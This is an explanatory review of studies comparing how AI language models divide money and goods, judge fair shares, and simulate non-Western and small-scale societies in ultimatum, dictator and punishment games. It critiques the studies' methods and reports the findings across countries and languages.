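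Adults also apply their fairness norms to young children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to redistribute real money between two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were far more inclined to make the payments equal. Tungodden told Science Norway that Chinese adults accepted inequality from luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegians accepted practically none between children. Children in the two places may therefore see adults treat the same luck differently from an early age.

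## How do AI models divide resources when no culture is named?

People who ask a chatbot how to share something rarely mention which society they live in. The answer then depends on the model's defaults, meaning what it does when the prompt describes only the people involved, the rules and the things to be shared. Researchers have measured these defaults by having models play the money games, divide goods among other people and judge a share of their own. Most of the experiments below don't name a society or ask in another language, though either can change the results.

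### Models as players

In an influential early study published in 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play a series of economic games and compared its choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. GPT-4's choices generally passed as human, and where they differed from typical human choices, they tended to be more generous and cooperative.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to four later models and reused the human data. As a dictator with $100, OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently gave away half. As a responder, it was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs. DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model also gave more than people did, and every model except DeepSeek-V3 would accept less than people would.

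In these two roles, GPT-4o looks more like the villagers of Yasawa than like American students. The villagers also shared generously, and most would have accepted an offer of nothing. The resemblance is probably superficial, because accepting any positive amount is the textbook solution to the ultimatum game, and a model trained on many textbooks may repeat it. Wang and colleagues also pooled all the human players, so their comparison can't show whether the models play more like people from some countries than from others.

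GPT-4o passed as human in every game, but a model can pass this test without matching the range of human choices. The economists repeatedly drew one choice by the model and one by a person, and checked which was more common among people. Suppose 40 percent of people give exactly half, and every other amount is less common. A model that always gives half would pass every time, because no person's choice is more typical. Yet a hundred copies of it would all give half, while most of a hundred people would give some other amount. Across the tasks, GPT-4o's choices varied only about a quarter as much as people's. A small Llama model's choices varied almost as much as people's, but it failed the test in two games.

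The answer format also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with a list of 21 options, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. The later field project asked responders about offers in steps of 10 percent, so a model that names its own minimum is answering under different conditions.

A model that is generous in one game may not be generous in another. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46 percent in a dictator game, where the giver gets nothing back, compared with an average of about 28 percent in published human experiments. But the same model sent only 16 percent in a trust game, even though it might have gained by sending more. In that game, the money grows before it reaches a stranger, who may send some back. Telling the model to be selfish lowered its dictator gift to 22 percent, while telling it to be generous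 raised the gift only to 49 percent.

### Offers, stakes and partners

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in the ultimatum game with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The table shows each model's average offer and the lowest share it would accept, both as percentages of the stake.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2 | 11.8 |
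| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9 | 36.3 |

The economists describe three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the *Star Trek* character, a model keeps almost everything and accepts almost any offer. In "human mode", it offers about half and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half. A single model can switch between these modes. The economists estimate that Gemma offered half of $10 to another AI but only about 5 percent of $10,000.

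Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, as the villagers in northeast India did. These models' offers fell by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 mini's offers didn't change with the stakes, and Gemma's rose on average. Four models offered 7 to 27 points more when they believed the responder was human, but Gemma offered 24 points less. Players in the field experiments always dealt with people, so only the models' results with human responders are comparable.

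In their explanations, the models mostly treated refusal as the main danger. Mistral advised a person playing against an AI to offer $9 of $10 to make acceptance more likely. That is poor advice for someone who wants money, and it wouldn't be safe everywhere, since Au and Gnau responders often refused very large offers. Some models also used game theory terms wrongly, for example by calling the game "zero-sum", although both players get nothing if the responder refuses.

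The models' offers were also sometimes inconsistent with their behaviour as responders. When the DeepSeek model advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering about 10 percent. Araujo and Uhlig used each model's own average minimum acceptable offer to predict how an AI responder would react. By that measure, all of these DeepSeek offers would have been rejected, leaving the person with nothing.

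Araujo and Uhlig compared the models with published averages and recruited no human players, so their experiment can show that a model is unusual but not which society it resembles. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) has the same limitation, as it compares twelve models with published human results. One of the twelve models matched the human average of 40 percent in the ultimatum game, and none matched human giving in the dictator game.

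In that benchmark's repeated common-fund game, people usually contribute less as the rounds go by. By default, seven of the 11 language models ended up contributing more than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. The human pattern isn't hard to produce, since a simple simulated player that responds to what others contribute reproduced the decline, going from 48 percent of its money to 7 percent.

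Defaults can also change quickly from one model to the next. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models on a game in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking 75 percent of a shared resource. When both players would get half if nobody took it, GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4-Nano took the larger share at most points in the game. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have corrected an earlier tendency to please users, but GPT-5.4-Nano is also a small model, and they could not separate the two explanations. Developers have since released newer models, so any measured default applies to one model at one time.

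### Players in India and China

Two studies compare models with people outside the West. Polachek and colleagues gave models the instructions and stakes from the experiment in northeast India, where villagers offered 19 percent on average in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37 percent. These offers are much closer to those of Western students than to the villagers', which is what we would expect if training had given the models a WEIRD sense of fairness. However, Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered between 2 and 6 percent.

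The instructions make even the high offers hard to interpret, because they gave the money-maximizing argument for the smallest possible offer. The original researchers chose this wording to draw out low offers. Americans who read it might also offer far less than 40 percent, but neither team tested a Western group with the same text. The gap between GPT-5.1 and the villagers could come from culture or from a difference in how people and models respond to a strong hint.

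Half of the models gave at least as much in the dictator game as they offered in the ultimatum game, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to understand that a responder can refuse. The field results suggest some caution about this interpretation, since the Maragoli also gave more in the dictator game, and the two averages were close in most other populations in the second project. The models' reaction to irrelevant information is a better sign of trouble. Telling them that they already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of nine models, four of them substantially, whereas prior earnings had made no clear difference to the villagers.

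In *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had ten models and 1,017 people play a version of the third-party punishment game. About 82 percent of the people were from China, and their average age was 24. In each of 60 rounds, an observer with 10 points saw how someone had divided 30 points, and could give up between 1 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished the divider 35 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for GPT-5, 13 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 83 percent for one version of Qwen3.

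The four models from Chinese developers punished more often than any of the others, at rates between 58 and 83 percent. Several American models were therefore closer to the behaviour of these mostly Chinese participants than the Chinese models were. A company's home country is evidently a poor guide to whose behaviour its models will match.

Lei and colleagues argue that the most capable models show more restraint, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only ten models. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored lowest on their text-only measure of capability, punished 44 and 36 percent of the time. Of all the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the closest to the human rate.

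These punishment rates are not pure defaults either, because the researchers gave the models profiles of participants, including their age, location and psychological test scores, and told them to forget that they were AI. Fewer than one in twenty participants came from the United States, so the experiment can show how much a model's behavior differs from that of young Chinese adults, but not whether it is closer to that of Americans.

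### What makes a division fair

An even split of $100 between two people reveals little about why a model chose it. The split leaves both people equally well off, gives neither a reason to envy the other and makes the poorer person as well off as possible. It is also consistent with maximizing the total, which is $100 however the money is divided. These aims conflict when the two people value the things being divided differently from each other.

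Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a bicycle, a guitar and a lamp. Ana values the bicycle at 45 points, the guitar at 20 and the lamp at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The numbers come from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), but the people and objects are invented.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
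| Lamp | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Equal outcomes |
| Bicycle | Guitar | 45 | 40 | Envy-freeness: neither prefers the other's share |
| Bicycle | Guitar and lamp | 45 | 65 | Maximin: the worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Bicycle and lamp | Guitar | 80 | 40 | Highest total value |

Each aim has a drawback. Equalizing outcomes leaves the guitar unused, and Ana would rather have Ben's bicycle than her lamp. Avoiding envy requires throwing away the lamp, because either person would envy the other for having it. Ana envies Ben under the maximin division, and Ben envies Ana under the division with the highest total.

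Another standard, proportionality, requires each of *n* people to receive at least 1/*n* of the total value, as that person judges it. Ana and Ben would each need 50 points, and no division of the three objects gives both of them that much. Exact fairness is often impossible when objects can't be cut up, so researchers also use weaker standards.

One of these, envy-freeness up to one item, allows Ana to envy Ben's share if removing one item from it would end her envy. When she has the bicycle and he has the guitar and lamp, she values his share at 55 and her own at 45. Without the lamp, his share would be worth only 20 to her, so the division passes.

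A person's maximin share is the most value they could guarantee themselves if they sorted the objects into piles, one for each person, and received the pile they value least. Ana does best by putting the bicycle in one pile and the remaining two objects in the other, so her maximin share is 45. This is a separate minimum for each person, unlike the maximin division in the table, which helps whoever ends up worst off.

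### Dividing things among other people

Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in ten small problems of this kind, 100 times each. The human answers came from a questionnaire that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe published in 2007.

People chose equal outcomes much more often than the models did. In one problem, exactly one division left everyone equally well off. About 33 percent of people chose it, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In another problem, a small amount of money could even out the shares. People found the equal division 55 percent of the time, GPT-4o 8 percent, Gemini 2 percent, and the other two models never.

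The results changed when the researchers listed four or five possible divisions and asked the models to pick the fairest. GPT-4o now chose the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in every problem they tried, and Claude chose it more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. These two models seem to favour an equal division when they see one but rarely construct one themselves. In their explanations, the models often handed out objects one at a time to whoever valued them most and made mistakes in comparing values, which supports this interpretation. Gemini and Llama almost never chose equality even from a list, so the difficulty of finding an equal division can't fully explain their results.

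Hosseini and Khanna treat the questionnaire answers as a single pool and don't compare people from different societies. Their results show that the models differed from these respondents, but not whether the models leaned towards or away from WEIRD norms.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro much larger sets of problems involving up to ten people. They told the models to divide the objects "fairly" without defining the word. On average, the models achieved 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total value.

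The models did much worse at avoiding envy. For each pair of people, the researchers removed the object that caused the most envy from one person's share, then calculated how much the other person valued their own share as a percentage of what remained. The score was the lowest percentage in the group, capped at 100. GPT-4o averaged 35 percent, Claude 36 and Gemini 17. In a typical division by GPT-4o, somebody valued their own share at about a third of another person's, even after the removal.

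The researchers compared the models with an established algorithm that multiplies everyone's values together and picks the division with the highest product. This discourages very unequal divisions, because one tiny share makes the whole product small. The algorithm scored 100 percent on the same test and achieved 86 percent of the highest total. The models' divisions achieved six to eight points more of the total value but lost most of the protection from envy.

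This may reflect a shortcut more than a theory of fairness. The models had to give the division without writing out any reasoning, and the simplest method is to give each object to whoever lists the highest number for it, which also produces the highest total. When the researchers grouped the numbers by object, making them easier to compare, Claude and Gemini achieved even higher totals.

But lack of ability doesn't fully explain the results. Cookson and colleagues also presented the task as an abstract puzzle, without mentioning fairness or people, and asked for a solution that limited envy. GPT-4o and Gemini kept their scores roughly steady as the conflict between envy and total value grew. When the researchers asked for the same property in terms of fairness, the two models' scores fell as the conflict grew. The models seem to have taken "fair" to include other considerations, such as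 total value. Claude favoured total value under both wordings.

Much of the conflict came from people who assigned higher values to every object. If one sibling claims to value every heirloom more than the others do, giving that sibling everything produces the highest total. Many people would object to this, and it also rewards exaggeration. On the division website Spliddit, each user has the same 1,000 points to spread over the objects, and the models avoided envy noticeably better with data from that site.

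The setting made little difference to how the models divided resources, whether these were heirlooms among siblings, machines among company teams or unnamed objects among unnamed people. In the field experiments, by contrast, Orma players seem to have followed different rules once a game reminded them of a *harambee*. The models were given only a line or so about each setting, however, and a fuller description might have had more effect. There was also no human comparison group, so the experiment doesn't show whose idea of fairness the models follow.

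### Judging one's own share

Deciding whether a share you receive is good enough is a different task from dividing. In their pirate experiment, Han and colleagues asked each model the same ten questions as each of the 150 people, which produced 1,500 answers per model. Each treasure contained ten objects.

The models matched individual human answers between 55 and 67 percent of the time. Random guessing would match about half of the answers to the yes-or-no questions. Phi-4, a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored highest. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, scored lowest, and the recent GPT-5.6-Terra reached 61 percent. No model could have matched every answer, because people disagreed with each other. When the researchers counted only the most common human answer to each question, agreement ranged from 60 to 82 percent, and the larger models still did no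 better.

The models were usually stricter than people. When asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra said yes 30 percent of the time. The difference was greatest for shares that met only the weaker standards. People accepted these about half the time, and the most advanced models almost never did. A strict standard can hurt the person a model represents when no exactly fair division exists. For example, a model negotiating for Ana might hold out for 50 points, even though no agreement could give both sides 50, and reject a deal she would have been happy with.

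Most of this difference disappeared when people and GPT-5.6-Terra were asked whether they would keep their share or swap it for another pirate's. People kept it 31 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26 percent. Many people evidently find a share acceptable even though they would prefer someone else's. GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to the two questions differed much less than people's did, as if a share were unacceptable whenever another pirate's was better.

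When a swap would benefit both pirates, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80 percent of the time. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

Nearly all of the human answers came from the United States and Canada, so the models differ from a WEIRD group. This counts against the simple idea that training on WEIRD text produces WEIRD judgments. The models might still be closer to Americans than to anyone else, but we can't tell without answers from other populations. Training on the human answers didn't solve the problem either. Phi-4 improved mostly by giving the most common answer more often, without getting better at separating shares that people found fair from those they didn't.

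### One model in several roles

GPT-4o gives a stranger half of $100, accepts $1 from a stranger who keeps $99, and leaves some people with very little when it divides objects for a group. Taken alone, the first result could suggest that the model is egalitarian, the second that it is indifferent to fairness, and the third that it favors the greatest total.

The contrast is even sharper for DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing as a dictator in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues but punished dividers 79 percent of the time as an observer in the experiment by Lei and colleagues. When Han and colleagues asked it whether its own share was acceptable, it said yes only 25 percent of the time.

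The prompts are a simpler explanation for this inconsistency than hypocrisy, which we might suspect in a person. One prompt included the fact that small gifts earn the most money, another included a personality profile, and the third included a numerical problem that the model could check against a formula. The model may have followed the strongest cue in each prompt instead of applying a single view of fairness to all three tasks.

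People also act differently in different roles, but their role changes what they stand to gain or lose. A model has nothing at stake in any role, so when its standard changes between roles, the change must come from the wording, format or difficulty of the task.

A manager who asks GPT-4o to draw up a fair holiday schedule may get one that satisfies the most preferences overall but leaves one employee with the worst weeks. If the manager instead wrote five possible schedules and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o would be more likely to choose the most equal one.

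## Can AI models imitate players from small-scale societies?

A model that proposes an even split by default might still be able to predict that a Machiguenga villager would offer much less. Researchers usually test this with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of a stated group. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) had a chatbot play as an Aché, Hadza, Machiguenga, Orma, Tsimane or Yanomami person. The first five peoples have taken part in field experiments, but as far as the three economists know, the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil have not. The economists later revised the article as *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, and a version of it was on the American Economic Association's 2026 programme.

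### Building a simulated villager

The economists call each simulated player a synthetic cultural agent. To build one, they searched Google for what characterizes the people being simulated. A program then downloaded the pages, cut them into passages of 2,000 words and picked the ten most relevant. A more advanced model such as GPT-4 used these passages to write a profile of the people's way of life, kinship, economy, politics and values. The published code limits each profile to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is less than a page.

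The economists gave the profile to GPT-3.5, a cheap model that was already old by then, and told it to answer as a representative member of the tribe. The stake was $10, described as a day's pay. They asked the agent about every split from nothing to the whole stake, in steps of 10 percent, instead of asking it to name an offer. The agent answered yes or no and gave a short reason. They repeated each question 100 times. They also put the questions to GPT-3.5 without a profile, as a stand-in for WEIRD people.

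### Simulated dictators

The table shows how often each agent said yes in the dictator game.

| Agent | Agreed to give nothing (100 runs) | Agreed to give half (100 runs) | Agreed to give any positive amount (1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Hadza | 7 | 2 | 29 |
| Machiguenga | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Orma | 11 | 4 | 24 |
| Tsimane | 21 | 3 | 25 |
| Yanomami | 1 | 0 | 3 |

González Bonorino and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the agents. They describe the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents as more self-interested than the Aché agent, because those two agreed to keep everything about 20 times in 100 and the Aché agent three times. This fits the contrast between the Machiguenga and Tsimane, whose families are self-reliant, and the Aché, who share meat.

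But the Aché agent also refused in every run to give half, and it agreed to positive gifts less than half as often as the Machiguenga agent. It turned down nearly every division, so its refusal to keep everything isn't evidence of generosity.

The wording of the question may have caused this result. In the prompt, an experimenter proposed giving "at most" a certain amount, and the model had to answer whether the player accepted this distribution. The prompt didn't explain what would happen if the player refused. In a real dictator game, the dictator can't refuse every division, because they keep whatever they don't give away.

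The agents also get the order of the peoples wrong. In the first field project, the Hadza gave less in the dictator game than the Orma or the Tsimane, but the Hadza agent agreed to give nothing least often of the three.

### Simulated bargaining

In the ultimatum game, the agents said yes much more often. The next table compares them with the real players in the first field project. The average approved offer weights each split by how many times the agent said yes to it, so it is only roughly comparable to a real average offer.

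| People | Real average offer | Agent's average approved offer | Real rejections of offers of 20% or less | Agent's rejections of 10% and 20% offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0 of 2 | 158 of 200 |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | no such offers | 154 of 200 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0 of 5 | 149 of 200 |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 9 of 21 | 173 of 200 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 10 | 107 of 200 |
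| Yanomami | no data | 46% | no data | 189 of 200 |

Real offers differ by 22 percentage points across the five peoples with field data, while the offers their agents approved differ by about three. The significant differences that González Bonorino and colleagues report between proposers must therefore come mainly from how often each agent answered yes, and hardly at all from the size of the offers it approved. For example, the Machiguenga agent answered yes 330 times in 1,100 and the Tsimane agent 181 times. The real Machiguenga made the lowest offers of the five peoples, but their agent had the highest rate of yes answers for offers of 50 or 60 percent.

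The agents did somewhat better as responders. The Hadza agent rejected low offers more often than the Machiguenga agent, as real Hadza do. The economists write that it also rejected significantly more than the Tsimane agent, but their table of comparisons shows no significant difference between those two. They acknowledge that every agent rejected far more offers than the real players did.

Without a profile, GPT-3.5 never agreed to give nothing as a dictator, and the ultimatum offer it approved most often was 60 percent. As a responder, it rejected almost every offer of half or less. American students play both games very differently, so the model without a profile is a poor stand-in for WEIRD people. Most of the agents with profiles also favoured offering 60 percent and rejected many offers, which suggests that the profiles only partly displaced the model's defaults.

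The economists also suggest that the agents' many rejections may reflect recent web pages, which may describe the communities after they grew and became more involved in markets. But the second field project found no consistent link between market integration and punishment, and the model rejected even more offers when it had no profile.

### Simulated and real Tsimane

The closest comparison is with the Tsimane, because Gurven asked responders in the village of Cosincho about each possible offer, much as the economists asked their agents.

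| Offer | Real responders who would accept | Tsimane agent's acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 33 | 2 of 100 |
| 10% | 32 of 33 | 14 of 100 |
| 20% | 33 of 33 | 37 of 100 |

The agent refused an even split 41 times in 100. It even refused the entire $10 in 44 runs.

This agent's answers would badly mislead a proposer who wanted to earn as much as possible. They imply that the best offer is 40 percent, which would earn the proposer about 35 percent of the stake on average (0.59 × 60). In Cosincho, offering 10 percent would have earned about 87 percent.

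The agent's reasons also don't sound much like the villagers'. In one run, it declined to offer $6 because, as a Tsimane, it valued "cooperation, social identity, and community well-being", which are more naturally reasons to be generous. Real Tsimane commonly told Gurven that you can give what you want.

A single agent also can't represent a people whose villages differ as much as the Tsimane's, and a general profile doesn't specify which village the agent comes from.

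### Why the agreement is weak evidence

González Bonorino and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance. They checked whether their agents reproduced three broad findings from the field: people are not purely selfish, societies differ, and economic and social conditions affect how people play. An agent could pass the first two checks even if its answers had nothing to do with the people it imitates. A model that answers somewhat erratically won't look purely selfish, and six different profiles will probably produce different answers. A better test would give some agents another society's profile and check whether they matched the field results less closely.

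Statistical significance doesn't help much here. Running one model a hundred times doesn't sample a hundred different people, and enough runs will make even a trivial difference between two prompts significant. The economists acknowledge that each agent stands for a single representative member and that they do not model variation within a population, although most of the variation in field offers is of that kind.

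Other simulations also lose this variation, and they seem to lose more of it for non-WEIRD populations. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measured how much of the real spread in people's answers remained when models simulated whole countries. After training meant to align it with human preferences, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.70 to 0.87 for WEIRD countries but 0.11 to 0.60 for the others. This training had widened the gap. A family of smaller models showed only a small gap at every stage of training.

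The yes-or-no format suits responders, since the second field project also asked them about every possible offer. It fits proposers less well, because a real proposer has to choose one amount. An agent that answers about each split separately can approve several offers or none, so the split it approves most often isn't really its most common offer, although the economists call it that.

They also make a mistake in the human figures they use for comparison. They list the Orma as offering about 31 percent in the ultimatum game and giving 40 to 50 percent in the dictator game. The first field project found 44 percent in the ultimatum game and 31 percent in the dictator game, so they seem to have swapped the two.

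### What the agents had read

The profiles drew on whatever the search found, which for the Hadza included Wikipedia, a National Graphic encyclopedia entry, a radio network's story about gut bacteria, a conservation group's page and a blog post calling their lifestyle "depression-proof". Pages like these tend to describe a people's ideals. The Hadza agent cited equality and fairness both when it refused to offer $6 and when it refused to accept $6, although it accepted the whole $10 in 83 of 100 runs. Popular articles are unlikely to say much about how reluctantly real Hadza often share meat, and that reluctance may predict what someone does with anonymous cash better than their ideals do.

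González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that WEIRD people wrote most of this material. They suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected, or gathering new information from the peoples themselves, as long as it doesn't come from their choices in experiments.

The opposite worry is that the agents had already seen the results of the field experiments, which were published long before GPT-3.5 was trained and might also turn up in a web search about the Machiguenga or the Hadza. The first version of the article treats the resemblance to human players as validation. The revised version acknowledges that the test doesn't meet a standard proposed by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, which requires that the results used to check a model be absent from its training data. The economists add that even repeating known results would be useful if it made the agents more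 representative.

This kind of leak would make a close match hard to interpret, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-3.5's agent failed to reproduce the Machiguenga's low offers. Leaks are a bigger concern for newer models, which may have memorized published results much better and could score well for that reason alone.

### Simulating before the fieldwork

Both versions of the article propose that researchers choose a population that has never played these games, build an agent for it, and run the simulation before any fieldwork, so that the agent can't have memorized the results.

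The Yanomami agent is the first half of such a test. González Bonorino and colleagues describe its behaviour as a dictator and a proposer as closer to textbook selfishness than that of the other agents. But a selfish dictator would always agree to give nothing, and this agent refused to do so in 99 of 100 runs. It accepted only four of the 1,100 divisions it saw in the dictator game. The economists speculate that exchanges among the Yanomami create lasting relationships and obligations, so a Yanomami player might refuse every division to avoid them. Refusals of large gifts in New Guinea suggest that something like this can happen. Without human data, though, nobody can tell whether the agent's refusals reflect something true about the Yanomami or just a tendency to say no.

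The economists also suggest using agents to prepare experiments. They planned a test of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them, and asked an Aché agent which foods would be suitable. It proposed palm pith and guava. This use is less risky because a researcher can check the suggestion with a few real people before relying on it.

No one appears to have published a repeat with current models, though it would be cheap, or a test against unpublished field data. González Bonorino and colleagues tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players and noticed no significant gain in reasoning or coherence, but they give no figures, and both models are long out of date.

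Experiments with later models give some reason for caution even where no culture is involved. In one ultimatum game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, responders received 40 of 100 points for refusing, so they earned more by refusing any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one trained specifically for reasoning set its minimum at 40. In a different game, reversing the order of the two possible actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. An agent that answers yes or no might be similarly sensitive to the order of those words.

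Two of the three economists have since tried another method, on countries instead of small-scale societies. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of 16 countries. The training used only whether a country had scored high or low on each of six traits, including trust and altruism, in an international survey. Mexico and Russia had scored low on all six, so their versions were trained on identical labels.

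The team then gave the models questions from a second survey without naming the country. On trust, the models' answers had a correlation of 0.74 with the scores their training was based on, but only 0.32 with the answers of people in those countries. With 16 countries, the plausible range for the second correlation runs from -0.22 to 0.77. For altruism, the correlation with people's answers was 0.19. The training on trust evidently still shaped the models' answers, but it didn't make them reliable predictors of how people in those countries answered.

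Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues list a test on new human data as the next step. They would have experts choose survey questions with and without the models' help, then compare the two selections in a pilot survey of real people. Even a good result would show only that the models help design surveys. It would not test the original proposal to predict how an unstudied people will divide money.

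## Do AI fairness judgments change with the country or language?

The two field projects covered fewer than 30 populations, but tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries have answered questionnaires about their moral values. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these questionnaires to test how accurately AI models estimate what people in different countries value.

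*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes how psychologists tested whether AI models could predict moral judgments in different countries. The psychologists took answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who had rated statements about morality from one to five, and weighted them to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times, producing 103,680 answers, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. Because the models were asked to predict people's ratings, their answers can be checked against the survey.

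The questionnaire covers six values: Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Two of them concern fair division. Equality is about people ending up with the same, and Proportionality is about rewards matching merit, so they roughly correspond to the egalitarian and meritocratic views of fairness. An older version had a single fairness score, which critics thought was too simple to capture disagreements about who should get what.

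The models overestimated the moral concerns of Americans, Canadians and Australians, and underestimated those of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. They also underestimated concern for Equality in most countries, especially less Westernized ones. Dolan reports no such pattern for Proportionality. So models whose own answers favour an even split can still underestimate how much other people value equality. If a manager in Lagos asks a chatbot what bonus scheme the staff would consider fair, it might suggest one with larger differences in bonuses than the staff would like.

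The psychologists measured a model's overall error for each country as the straight-line distance between two points, with the survey's six average ratings as the coordinates of one and the model's six as the coordinates of the other. If a model is half a point too low on all six values, the distance is about 1.2 (√(6 × 0.5²)), the same as if it were right about five values and 1.2 points off on the sixth. The largest distances were for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, but a large distance doesn't show that a model is wrong about fairness in particular.

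In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says the models portray people in less WEIRD countries "as less morally concerned than they actually are". Part of the difference could arise because people in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and a model that missed this habit would underestimate their ratings of every value. People who rate one statement at a time can also endorse both equality and merit, whereas a spectator with $6 to divide has to choose between them. The ratings are therefore a looser guide to fair division than the 60-country spectator data.

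The errors don't seem to come from asking the questions in English. The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern. However, the main survey was online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to other countries than most people where they live.

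### From "Which Humans?" to later models

Mohammad Atari, one of the four psychologists, had argued with other colleagues in *Which Humans?* (2023) that anyone who calls a model human-like should say which humans it resembles. UMass Amherst's *Mohammad Atari Discusses Research on the Morality of AI* summarizes the finding that language models tend to repeat the values of WEIRD societies because of their training data.

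Later models do better, but they still do worse for non-Western countries than for Western ones. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models' answers with two international surveys, one covering 19 moral topics in 55 countries and the other eight topics in 39 countries. The best models matched people's answers closely overall, but the match was consistently better for Western regions.

Naming a country in the prompt brings a model's expressed values closer to that country's in most cases. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) found that, by default, GPT models expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that prompts specifying a culture reduced this bias for 71 to 81 percent of 107 countries, but not for the rest. The surveys behind these findings cover moral and social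 values in general. A model could learn from them to predict what Nigerians think about religion or family life, but not how they would share a windfall.

### Giving and punishing in 74 countries

The Global Preferences Survey comes closer to the money games. It asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how much of an unexpected sum they would donate to a good cause, which resembles a dictator's decision. It also asked how willing they were to punish someone for treating them unfairly, or for treating others unfairly, even if doing so left them worse off. These questions resemble the choices of a responder and of the observer in the third-party punishment game, but nobody had money at stake.

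In a 2026 simulation of the survey, researchers wrote persona prompts describing individual respondents by age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability. They put the questions to seven models, mostly in the local language. They then checked whether, within each country, people who scored higher in the survey also scored higher in the simulation.

Averaged across the models, the correlation was positive in about 93 percent of 74 countries for altruism, 85 percent for willingness to punish unfairness and 83 percent for returning favours. For trust it was positive in 51 percent, about the rate expected from guessing.

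This standard is easy to meet because any correlation above zero counts. If older people in a country give more than younger people, a model that reproduces this difference will pass even if it doubles everyone's donation. A model can also pass in most countries and still give strange results in a few. DeepSeek-V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same altruism score, so there was no correlation to calculate.

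One model, GPT-4o mini, answered both in local languages and in English. For willingness to punish, the correlation was positive in 65 countries in the local languages and in 73 in English. For trust, it was positive in 62 countries in the local languages and in 27 in English. But because of a programming error in the local-language run, the script discarded answers of zero on certain questions and asked again until the model gave a different number. Comparing the two runs therefore can't show how much of the difference came from language.

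### Which countries models simulate best

A model can be accurate on average but inaccurate for particular countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, measured how evenly models' accuracy is spread across 59 countries. They had models simulate 2,420 groups, defined by country and by traits such as age, education and income, and compared the results with answers to the World Values Survey.

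The researchers compared the whole spread of answers, so a model that gives everyone in a group the most common answer scores lower. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so a perfect match scores 1. They measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the country scores by their mean.

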